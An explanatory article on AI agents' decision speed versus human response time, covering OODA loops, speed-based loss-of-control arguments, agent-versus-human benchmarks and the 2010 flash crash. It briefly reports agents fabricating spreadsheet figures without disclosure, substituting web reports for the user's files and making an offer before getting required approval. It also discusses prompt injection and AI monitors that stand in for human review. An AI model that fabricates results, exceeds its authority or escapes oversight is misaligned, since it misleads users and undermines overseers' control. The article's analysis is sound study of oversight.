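# AI decision speed and human response time

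## What a decision loop is and how to compare two of them

AI decision speed is the time an artificial intelligence system takes to register a situation, decide what to do and do it. Human response time is the time from the first available sign of a problem to an action that affects it. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools, can complete an action in seconds. A company may need days to respond to trouble the agent causes, and a government may need months or years. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether that gap means humans will lose control of the systems they build. Soldiers, stock exchange operators and computer security staff had similar worries before AI agents existed.

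A slow response is good enough if the damage happens even more slowly, so comparing raw speeds doesn't show whether a response is fast enough. Most discussions use terms from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot.

### Boyd's loop

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of observing a situation, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. John Boyd (1927–1997), a pilot and later a colonel in the US Air Force, developed the best-known version, usually called OODA after the initials of its four steps. He published almost nothing and spread his ideas through more than 1,500 briefings.

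The idea grew out of aircraft performance. *Fast transients?* (2010), a short history of one of Boyd's terms, explains that until about the late 1960s designers had concentrated on helping a fighter gain energy, which in practice meant flying higher and faster. In a briefing he finished in August 1976, Boyd argued that a fighter should also be able to lose energy quickly, and to switch between gaining and losing it faster than its opponent. On the next chart he extended the argument from dogfights to conflict in general, saying that the way to win is to operate at a faster tempo than the adversary.

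Boyd had a psychological mechanism in mind. If one side changes the situation, then changes it again before the other has made sense of the first change, the slower side acts on an outdated picture, and its next picture will be outdated too. Boyd claimed that confusion and disorder follow, because the slower side cannot form a mental image that matches what it faces. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) reproduces a later slide that names all four steps of the loop.

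Boyd's main example was the Korean War, in which American F-86 Sabres supposedly shot down ten MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, although the MiG climbed and accelerated better. He credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let the pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let him act on a decision sooner. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, withdraws the ten-to-one figure, which he had repeated in his own book. He cites newer estimates, including one of about 5.8 to 1 and another of between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. The historians who estimated 5.8 to 1 put the ratio at only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 to 1 against everyone else, which suggests that training mattered more than the canopy or controls. The correction removes the most impressive number Boyd's followers had, but it does not refute Boyd, who said the loop came from flight tests of two prototype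 fighters.

Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, an edition of Boyd's lectures, point out that he never drew the simple four-step circle that now stands for his work. "Go faster" is also a poor summary of what he taught. They take his main theme to be adaptability. On that reading, orientation matters most, because a side that cycles quickly through a mistaken picture of the situation repeats its mistake more often.

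### The same steps in a machine and in an institution

| | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Reads a web page, a file or a tool's output | Interprets it in light of its training and the task so far | Picks the next step | Runs code, sends an email, places an order |
| Company | Staff notice an alarm or a complaint | Engineers look for the cause | A manager with the authority chooses a remedy | Engineers repair the system or switch it off |
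| Legislature | Members hear of a harm from voters, agencies or the press | Committees take evidence | Members vote | Agencies write detailed rules and enforce them |
| Research field | Someone reports a surprising result | Others try to reproduce and explain it | Specialists come to accept or reject it | Researchers build on it or change their methods |

An AI agent completes its decision loop in seconds, while a legislature can take years to complete one, a lag that scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. There is precedent for treating a research field as a decision loop too. In a 1992 briefing, Boyd described science and engineering as self-correcting processes of this kind.

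The table leaves out handovers between people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating how likely reactor staff are to fail at an urgent task. It divides their work almost as Boyd did, into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, but adds a fifth function, coordination between teams. An agent working alone doesn't need to coordinate, but a large company has to do it repeatedly, and groups of agents may have to as well. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that a swarm of agents with different knowledge and authority would have to settle who knows what and who can sign off, much as human staff do, and that doing tasks faster could make this harder. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument is a reason to doubt that an organisation of agents would work as fast as its members.

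One organisation can also run several loops at different speeds. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers the claim that conflict between hackers moves at network speed at the tactical level and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels.

Human approval is mostly a formality unless the reviewer can complete all four steps of the decision loop. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers have real control only if they have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and a way to change what happens next. These requirements correspond to observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

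### Latency and throughput

"Fast" can mean low latency or high throughput. Latency is how long one decision or task takes from start to finish. Throughput is how many decisions or tasks a system completes per unit of time, including those it runs in parallel. Processor speed affects both but doesn't fully determine either.

An agent that finishes a task in one minute delivers 60 results an hour, while a thousand agents that each need an hour deliver 1,000 in total. The single agent is better for someone who needs one answer urgently, but the thousand slower agents produce more output for a reviewer to check.

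Low throughput can also lengthen response time. Suppose a human reviewer spends six minutes on each result and so completes ten an hour. With the thousand slow agents, the backlog grows by 990 results an hour. After eight hours it reaches 7,920, and a new result will wait 792 hours for review. Each review still takes six minutes, but the response now takes several weeks. This is why *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats superhuman speed and superhuman scale together in explaining why oversight is difficult. Hiring more reviewers helps with a backlog but not with an emergency that is over in a minute, because each review still takes six.

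Presenting information better helps only partly. *Relic* (2026) describes an organisation of AI agents whose designers changed what the human in charge could see but left its internal workings the same. The clearer view cut the time needed to understand a situation. Human deliberation then became the step that limited the speed of the whole process, and in some interactions useful work moved ahead while the person was still thinking. *Relic* therefore separates the time needed to understand what the machines are doing from the slowness of human deliberation once the situation is clear. Making the agents wait at every consequential decision would solve the second problem, but it would sacrifice most of their speed.

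### The response-time test

Response time is a sum:

response time = time to observe + time to orient + time to decide + time to act

Time to irreversible harm is how long a process can run before its damage can no longer be undone. People keep control if the sum is shorter than the time to irreversible harm.

An invented example shows how much the right-hand side of that comparison matters, even when the program's speed stays the same. A company runs a program that places an order with a supplier every ten seconds, and a team reviews its log each morning, by which time the program has placed 8,640 orders since the last review. Suppose a fault starts just after a review and appears in the log immediately. The team sees it 24 hours later, then takes 20 minutes to understand it, ten to agree on a remedy, and five to stop the program and cancel the bad orders, for a response time of 24 hours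 and 35 minutes. If suppliers ship after an hour and take nothing back, the harm is final after 360 orders and the team is almost a day late. If suppliers accept cancellations for a month, the team has used about a thirtieth of the time available.

In the version with the one-hour limit, an alarm that reached an engineer within five minutes would cut the response time to 40 minutes, and the company would keep control. Nobody would have to think faster, because nearly all the delay came from the meeting schedule.

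Nuclear engineers already use a comparison like this. NRC guidance on fires that drive operators out of a reactor's control room defines a "system time window", which closes when action no longer helps, typically because damage to the core or other components has become irreversible. The operators have to finish their work within that window, minus any delay before they have the cues they need. The test for AI needs the same correction, so both times have to be measured from the first available sign. If a fault stays hidden for the first 50 minutes of a one-hour window, people have ten minutes to respond.

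According to the guidance, the crew must leave when smoke and heat fill the room. If the fire destroys the controls instead, nothing forces the crew to decide, and it may hesitate until too little time remains for the work that follows. A company watching an AI agent misbehave in small ways is probably closer to the second case, because nothing forces it to decide either.

In practice, the time required and the time available are both uncertain, so the NRC's reliability method estimates the chance that the first exceeds the second. It combines this with the chance that the crew gets the task wrong for other reasons, such as misreading the situation. If the chance of being late is one in ten and the chance of being wrong is one in five, the formula gives a 28 per cent chance of failure (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). Acting in time is necessary for control but does not guarantee a good decision.

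Computer security has its own version, P > D + R, from the security writer Winn Schwartau. A defence holds if protection (P) lasts longer than detection (D) and reaction (R) together. In his illustration, robbers at a jewellery shop with no protection have 121 seconds, the time the alarm and the police need. A window that resisted hammers for three minutes would stop them even if the police came no faster. People can therefore meet the condition by delaying the harm as well as by responding faster.

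The slow step in a decision loop varies from case to case. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) used a public database of data breaches to measure how long steps took. Among 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, discovery took 198 days on average. Only five incidents had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to remove the data, which ranged from two days to two months. In the four that allow a direct comparison, the data was gone before anyone noticed. Five cases are very few, and the records stop in 2016, but in these cases the slow step was observing. The paper opens with a case in which the slow step was acting. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight told ground control that he had hijacked his own aircraft. Faster detection would not have helped, because he landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning and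 the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8, so it could not escort him.

Some actions leave people no time to respond. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database does irreversible harm in one step, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work against such actions. People then have to intervene beforehand, by requiring approval or withholding the power to act. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is impossible for people to approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends choosing where humans decide based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For harms that take minutes, people can set an automatic halt, a rule that makes a machine stop a process when it crosses a threshold. People then orient and decide before the emergency, at human speed.

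### Objections to the model

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany, Daniels (2021) doubts that the loop scales from a duel to strategy. Boyd's pilot had one opponent and a limited set of inputs. In a large force, many people run interdependent loops at different paces, and haste can spread the effects of bad information from one loop to the next. Daniels adds that the best moment to act may not be the earliest one. The British officer J. P. Storr went further and denied that armies have OODA loops at all, because they observe, orient and act continuously and at several levels at once. He estimated that a division that took the steps strictly in turn would need at least 36 hours per cycle, and real divisions have reacted far faster.

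These objections weaken Boyd's claim about confusion more than they weaken the response-time test. The test depends only on when someone's action takes effect, not on whether anyone panics, so it applies even when the two sides aren't fighting, as with a parliament and a trading program. Storr's point does require a correction to adding up the steps, though. The true response time is shorter than the sum if steps overlap, and longer than the sum for any one institution if several must act in sequence.

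The other objection concerns the machine's side of the comparison. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay on the website of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, argues that speed is irrelevant if an adversary controls a system's inputs. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their eyes and radar, but an agent that reads the open internet takes in text that anyone may have written. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats instructions planted in that text as legitimate. An attacker who can supply what the agent observes does not need to be faster than it. A faster loop also leaves less time for checking, so an agent that decides in milliseconds can be compromised just as quickly.

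Speed is not the same as advantage, so a fast agent may be a poor asset to its owner. This does little to help the people overseeing it, because an agent deceived into following an attacker's instructions still acts every few seconds and can cause irreversible harm just as quickly. Limiting what the agent can do without further authorisation lengthens the time to such harm, because the limit holds whether or not the agent or anyone watching has detected the deception.

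## The argument that faster thinking will leave humans behind

By 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had spent about twelve years trying to convince people that AI could wipe out humanity. When he told a specific story about how it might happen, listeners thought of a way to avoid that particular disaster and stopped worrying. That year he recommended starting with AI's speed instead, and showing people a slow-motion video.

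### Critch's video and the figure of 10 million

The video, by the photographer Adam Magyar, shows people at a railway station in such slow motion that most of them look like statues. Critch put the slowdown at about 100 times. Magyar seems to have filmed at 1,300 frames a second, and playing that back at 50 frames a second would slow it only 26 times, but the people barely move either way.

Critch's claim about AI is far larger. Transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, can switch about 10 million times as fast as brain cells can fire, so he thinks digital minds might eventually run 10 million times as fast as human ones. He doesn't show his working. The figure probably comes from dividing a chip's clock rate of about 1 gigahertz, or a billion ticks a second, by the 100 or so times a second that a fast neuron fires:

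1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

If the ratio carried over to thought, the machine would have more subjective time than a person, meaning it would fit more thinking into each hour on the clock. It would do as much thinking in one second as a person does in 116 days. It would do 190 years' worth in a ten-minute meeting and 10 million years' worth in a calendar year. Critch asks his listeners to picture humanity getting through that year safely when, to the machines making the decisions, people are about as lively as plants or rocks. He adds that it makes no difference whether one AI is in charge or a whole economy of them.

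### Grace's argument, premise by premise

The video doesn't explain why slow creatures must lose control. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart spelled out the missing steps in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*. AI Impacts researches the future of AI. "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

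Grace, the primary author, starts from the claim that advancing AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, other technologies and society. She also lists the obvious objection that nobody knows whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other technologies do.

She then argues that people lose control as change gets faster, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Control here means ordinary safety work, such as noticing a problem, dealing with it while it is small, and understanding a situation before choosing what to do. She compares this to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. This step is close to the response-time test and is the most convincing in the argument, but it has the same limitation, because faster change is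 dangerous only if harm becomes irreversible before people can act. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a shorter companion list, adds that the human pace isn't fixed, because AI will probably also speed up how people take part in decisions.

Grace then raises the possibility that events become so fast that human involvement is negligible, but she doesn't say how fast that would be. This premise depends heavily on how much faster than people machines think. A machine that thought 10 million times as fast as a person would surely make human involvement negligible, while one that worked eight times as fast might not.

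Her remaining premise is that a future people no longer choose is likely to be bad for them. The counterargument is that civilisation's survival may never have depended much on people deliberately directing it. That would be reassuring if nobody were directing events, but it is less so if machines are making choices of their own.

Grace lists two more general objections. Human extinction would be an extremely rare kind of event, so anyone predicting it has a heavy burden of proof. The same reasoning would also support worry about many technologies, a lot of which turned out fine. Anyone applying it to AI therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply equally to the telegraph. The best candidate explanation is that the telegraph only carried decisions faster, whereas an AI system can also make them.

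Grace uses "speed" to cover four things: AI systems acting faster than the people they replace, new AI systems arriving faster, other inventions such as weapons arriving faster, and society changing faster. Critch's video illustrates only how fast AI systems act. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Grace quotes, was worried about how fast new ones arrive. He wrote in 2021 that if very capable systems follow soon after the first serious warning, researchers and governments will have little time to act on it.

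Both versions seem to persuade some people. Critch tried his speech on about 30 people, showing half of them the video, and thought that those who saw it spent longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. Grace and Young ran a larger test, which Grace reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* They polled around 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again.

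In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent. The speed argument was among the three that raised estimates most. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Grace calls the poll small and scrappy. It measured how much the arguments persuaded 500 people, which is no evidence that the arguments are true.

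### Clock speed and thinking speed

The figure of 10 million comes from comparing one clock cycle of a chip with one firing of a neuron, neither of which is a thought. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calculated how many clock cycles a language model needs to produce anything useful.

His example was the A100, a graphics processor that companies widely used to run AI. It ticks about once a nanosecond, but each access to its nearest memory takes around 30 ticks. The basic operation in a neural network is a matrix multiplication, and the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds to do even the smallest one. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has to do roughly 200 of these in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word:

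200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the model produces 50 tokens a second, not far from the speed at which people read. Each token takes about 20 million clock ticks, which more than cancels Critch's factor of 10 million. The chip can work on many requests during those 20 milliseconds, so its throughput is much better than its latency. But each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't skip ahead by working in parallel.

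The same correction applies to the brain, which also needs many firings to think of anything. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Zheng and Meister, found that people doing very different things process information at a similar rate, around 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only differences that affect the result, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard she presses it. If both clocks are misleading, comparing finished output makes more sense. By one rough estimate in the discussion under Erdil's post, a fast typist produces a word a second and a model at 50 tokens a second produces about 20 words, so the model is 20 times as fast.

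The figure of fifty tokens a second reflected the hardware of early 2024, not a physical limit. An engineer who works on AI chips replied that a machine with a dedicated circuit for every connection in a network could run about a million times as fast as a brain. He calculated that it would need some 310,000 times as much silicon as a normal chip. Erdil objected that a single chip of that kind for a brain-sized network would be more than a kilometre across, so that even signals travelling at the speed of light would limit it to about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that the work could be split among thousands of smaller chips. He also conceded that nobody would build such a machine for now, because slower hardware shared by many users earns far more money.

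An enormous speed advantage may be physically possible, but a factor of 10 million is a poor estimate of what anyone will have soon. Some people who rejected that number in reply to Critch thought a factor of 100 was quite plausible, perhaps using 100 times the energy.

### How much faster agents finish a job

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed AI agents and people on the same 16 realistic office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Four agent setups then attempted every task. The freelancers could use any software, including AI tools, and about a quarter used AI.

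On tasks that both sides completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. They needed 11.7 per cent of the human time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.883) ≈ 8.5

Leaving out the failures was sensible, because an agent that gives up early looks fast, but there were many of them. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than the humans'. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports its user had supplied and searched the web for different ones. An answer that arrives in an eighth of the time may still be fabricated, so someone has the extra work of checking it.

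Those agents are now well out of date, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. On a standard set of desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8 per cent, compared with a human reference score of 72.4 per cent, and took about 90 seconds per task. Yet the paper names speed and cost as main obstacles to wider use of such agents.

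Newer estimates of the ratio vary widely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put it at "typically several times" in the May 2026 update of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they look up less and often write a program in one go. (METR's better-known "time horizons" measure how long a task takes a human expert, not how long an agent runs.) For accounting work, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports median agent runs of 7 to 12 minutes against an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors, which makes the agents roughly 10 to 100 times as fast. Newer agents still fail more often than people on some work. In *Buildrix* (2026), a test in building engineering, 21 per cent of the agents' runs failed and none of the engineers' did.

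The accounting ratio is uncertain because the human times are estimates that leave out senior review and rework. All these ratios also come from work that involves a lot of reading and writing, and people can be faster than AI at tasks that need quick reactions. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and people on games and web tasks that kept running while the player thought. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the best agent 31.7 per cent. Across the whole set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent when the tasks were paused while it thought and 14 per cent when they kept running.

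On the web tasks, such as winning an auction before bidding closed, the best agent succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time and people only 7.3 per cent, probably because people needed longer to read unfamiliar rules. An agent can therefore be too slow to play a snake game but still get through written instructions faster than a person, though none of these results is close to a factor of 10 million.

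### From fast thinking to fast results

Even a very fast thinker may finish a job only slightly sooner, because most jobs include steps that thinking doesn't shorten. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the effect in 1967, for computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his formula to people working with AI:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on steps that get faster, and s is how many times as fast those steps become. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine of them thinking and one waiting for a delivery. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes, but the delivery still takes an hour. The job now takes 65.4 minutes, so it is about nine times as fast overall. If thinking had taken only half the original time, the job would become about twice as fast.

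| Share of the work that gets faster (p) | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 10 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 million |

However fast the machine is, the whole job cannot speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that the machine speeds up. Critch's picture corresponds to the bottom right cell of the table, where thinking is the whole job. One row up, 1% of the work stays at its old pace, so making the rest 10 million times faster makes the whole job only about 100 times faster.

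The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, warns that in real work some steps overlap, and that a faster step may save no time if its output was already waiting in a queue for the next mandatory review.

Checking is often the step that stays slow. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI, compared models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals took 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, so it needed about four and a half minutes. But an expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's work, and graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human one only 39 per cent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 per cent, the average task takes

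4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

and the speed-up falls from 90 to 1.12. Letting the model try repeatedly raises it to 1.39. The fastest model in the comparison, GPT-4o, was 327 times as fast as the experts and so often inferior that using it would have made them slower than working alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these scenarios from average times and did not observe anyone working this way. They point out that reviewers would get quicker with practice and that human work needs review too. Models have also improved a great deal since, but even one that took no time and never made a mistake would leave the expert with 109 minutes of checking, for a speed-up of about 3.7 times. Checking also slowed some of the freelancers whom Wang and colleagues recorded. Those who handed AI the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower, partly because of the time they spent verifying and debugging,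 while those who used it for a single step worked 24.3 per cent faster.

The physical world adds delays too. A drone whose controller thinks faster turns no faster, and it still needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Building faster machinery quickly gets expensive, because the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed. Moving something 100 times as fast takes at least 10,000 times the energy. Ordinary software also makes an agent wait. In most setups, two or three seconds pass between an agent's click and its next view of the screen. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to a few thousandths of a second, the agent sometimes looked before a menu or dialog box had opened, and the extra looking and waiting could cancel out the time saved.

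An AI system that thinks fast can also run out of useful things to think about while it waits for information or for people to act. It learns nothing about a plan that people make in a room without electronics. If it needs someone to sign a document, deliver something or change their mind, it has to wait until they do.

### Why a smaller gap could be enough

People who take the speed argument seriously have good answers to much of this. They can replace the factor of 10 million with a factor of 100, which still gives one side of a conflict less than four days to think for every year the other side gets. Few generals or company directors would accept that, even if they had a perfectly secure room to meet in. Ordinary supervision also looks thin at that speed, because an agent working 100 times as fast as a person does 100 days' worth of work between a company's daily log checks. This reply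 is strongest where the work consists of reading, writing and code, and weaker where something has to be built or moved.

Another answer is that one AI system can become thousands, because software is easy to copy. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed agent teams of different sizes. Larger teams finished sooner when the pieces of a task were independent, though the speedup stayed well below the maximum given by Amdahl's formula. When each step depended on the one before, adding agents saved almost no time. Copies therefore can't speed up a long chain of reasoning or a slow experiment, but they can take on many more tasks at once. This can shorten the wait for human agreement when anyone's agreement will do, because the system can ask ten thousand people at the same time and go ahead with the first who accepts. If it needs a particular person's agreement, it still has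 to wait for that person.

The most important answer is that people can remove the slow human step, and competition gives them a reason to. Once machines are reasonably fast, most of the remaining gain comes from reducing the human share of the work. For example, a firm might have an AI that is 100 times as fast as its staff, with people still doing a tenth of the original work. According to the table, buying an AI that is 10 million times as fast would raise the firm's overall speed-up from about 9 to 10. Cutting the human share to a hundredth instead would raise it to 50.

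AI companies are already doing this in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes staff who review only some of the cases that AI monitors flag, often after other AI agents have looked at them first. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' runs get further review. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of those, or at most one in a million of all transcripts. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers if the monitors catch what matters, but human review no longer limits speed much, and safety now depends on the monitors.

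AI cannot yet fully replace human reviewers. In *FinancialAuditBench*, ten models reviewed accounting documents that might contain errors. Each model raised the average score but made some documents worse, so a firm that expects mistakes to be expensive has a reason to keep its human reviewers. AI Impacts notes that people already own plenty of software far superior to them and have not lost power to it. That is reassuring as long as the owners decide which steps to hand over to the software.

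Sometimes an agent acts without waiting for a person to decide. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents into simulated workplaces where other AI models played their colleagues. The agents passed 92.8 per cent of the checks on technical skill but only 69.7 per cent of those that depended on their relationship to other people, such as knowing whose approval they needed. Giving them more time to reason reduced failures to act by 30 per cent but failures to hold back by only 10 per cent. In one task, the agent was a television programming director, and an advertiser had lost its slot in the schedule. The agent was supposed to get the sales manager's written agreement before offering another slot, but in two runs out of three it made the offer first. In one of those runs, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the email had already reached the customer.

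## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and the automatic halts that followed

Financial firms automated most individual buying and selling decisions long before AI agents existed. By 2010, programs that followed fixed instructions did much of the trading in American shares. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, in what traders call the flash crash. An automatic halt stopped the fall in the market where it began. Regulators then spent years working out what had happened and extending such halts to other markets.

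### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It traded only on the electronic system of CME, a Chicago exchange company. Two federal agencies investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study of the trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' joint staff report at length.

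At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. Prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were scarce. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

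Trading volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb, because it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If they traded 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, the program would sell another 900 in the next, even though no new buyer had appeared. Something similar happened in the 14 seconds before the halt, when high-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and hold few contracts for long, traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

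By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. According to CME Group's testimony five days later, the price then fell 12.75 points, or slightly more than 1 per cent, in about half a second.

CME's system had a safeguard against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the cascade would move the E-mini by more than 6 points, the system paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until an auction set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

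The five-second pause probably gave buyers the chance to return, though a single event can't prove that it caused the recovery. The recovery didn't depend on the fund stopping its sales, because its program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were already rising. Few people can read a screen, understand it and place an order in that time, so many of the new orders must have come from other programs.

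Individual shares had no comparable pause and kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a cent because the only bids left were placeholders that dealers had entered to meet a duty to quote a price. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were close to where they had started.

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60 per cent off. Those sellers' losses therefore took hours to become irreversible, rather than a fraction of a second. Sales at half price fell short of the threshold, so those sellers got nothing back.

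### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders, based on their behaviour in the three days before the crash. These accounts did 34 per cent of the trading on those days and 29 per cent on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000 without taking far larger risks than usual.

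The study compared changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship hardly changed for the high-frequency traders while the market was falling. They bought in the early minutes, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further. Slower firms in the same business changed their pattern and kept what they had bought until after the pause.

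The fast traders didn't cushion price moves on normal days either. They made 34 per cent of all purchases of contracts already on offer, but 58 per cent of those that used up the last contracts at the old price just before a rise. That fits a strategy of buying from slower traders who haven't updated their prices yet.

These are correlations, and the data leave out orders that never led to a trade, so the study can't show how much the fast traders contributed to the fall. It does suggest that a supervisor looking for programs behaving oddly would have found little wrong with the busiest ones. The trouble came when normal trading met a highly unusual order. CME's halt still worked because it depended on the price and didn't require anyone to work out which trader was at fault.

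### The human timetable

Both agencies announced a review on the day of the crash but took much longer to finish responding. The table lists the dates of the official reports, which come from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and the dates of the main rules.

| Date | Time since the crash | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | 12 days | Staff publish preliminary findings |
| 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks | SEC approves the first halts for individual S&P 500 shares |
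| 30 September 2010 | Nearly 5 months | Staff publish full findings |
| 18 February 2011 | 9 months | An advisory committee recommends further rules |
| June 2012 | 2 years | SEC approves "limit up-limit down" as a trial |
| July 2012 | 2 years | SEC orders a consolidated audit trail |
| April 2013 | Nearly 3 years | Limit up-limit down takes effect |
| April 2019 | Nearly 9 years | SEC makes limit up-limit down permanent |
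| June 2020 | 10 years | Brokers start reporting share trades to the audit trail |

The first halts stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent within the previous five. Because they reacted to trades that had already happened, erroneous trades could trigger them. This happened with the Washington Post Company's shares within a week of the SEC's approval.

Limit up-limit down mostly solves that problem by preventing such trades. Computers calculate a band around a share's average price over the last five minutes, and nobody can trade outside it. The band extends 5 per cent either way for most large companies and is wider for others. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A mistyped order far from the current price therefore has no effect, but a real fall still halts trading.

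Observing and orienting took up much of the regulators' time. E-minis traded only on CME, so it could give the CFTC a complete record with account numbers. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and staff had to piece together their separate records. The consolidated audit trail is a single database meant to follow every order from entry to trade or cancellation. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader working from his parents' house, with contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. The staff report hadn't mentioned him. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

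But regulators could act before they had fully explained the crash, because choosing a sensible point at which to pause trading is much easier than explaining a crash. The first halts for shares came nearly four months before the full findings. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly stop trading when prices swung too far, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*.

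### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no such automatic halt on the program that failed on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

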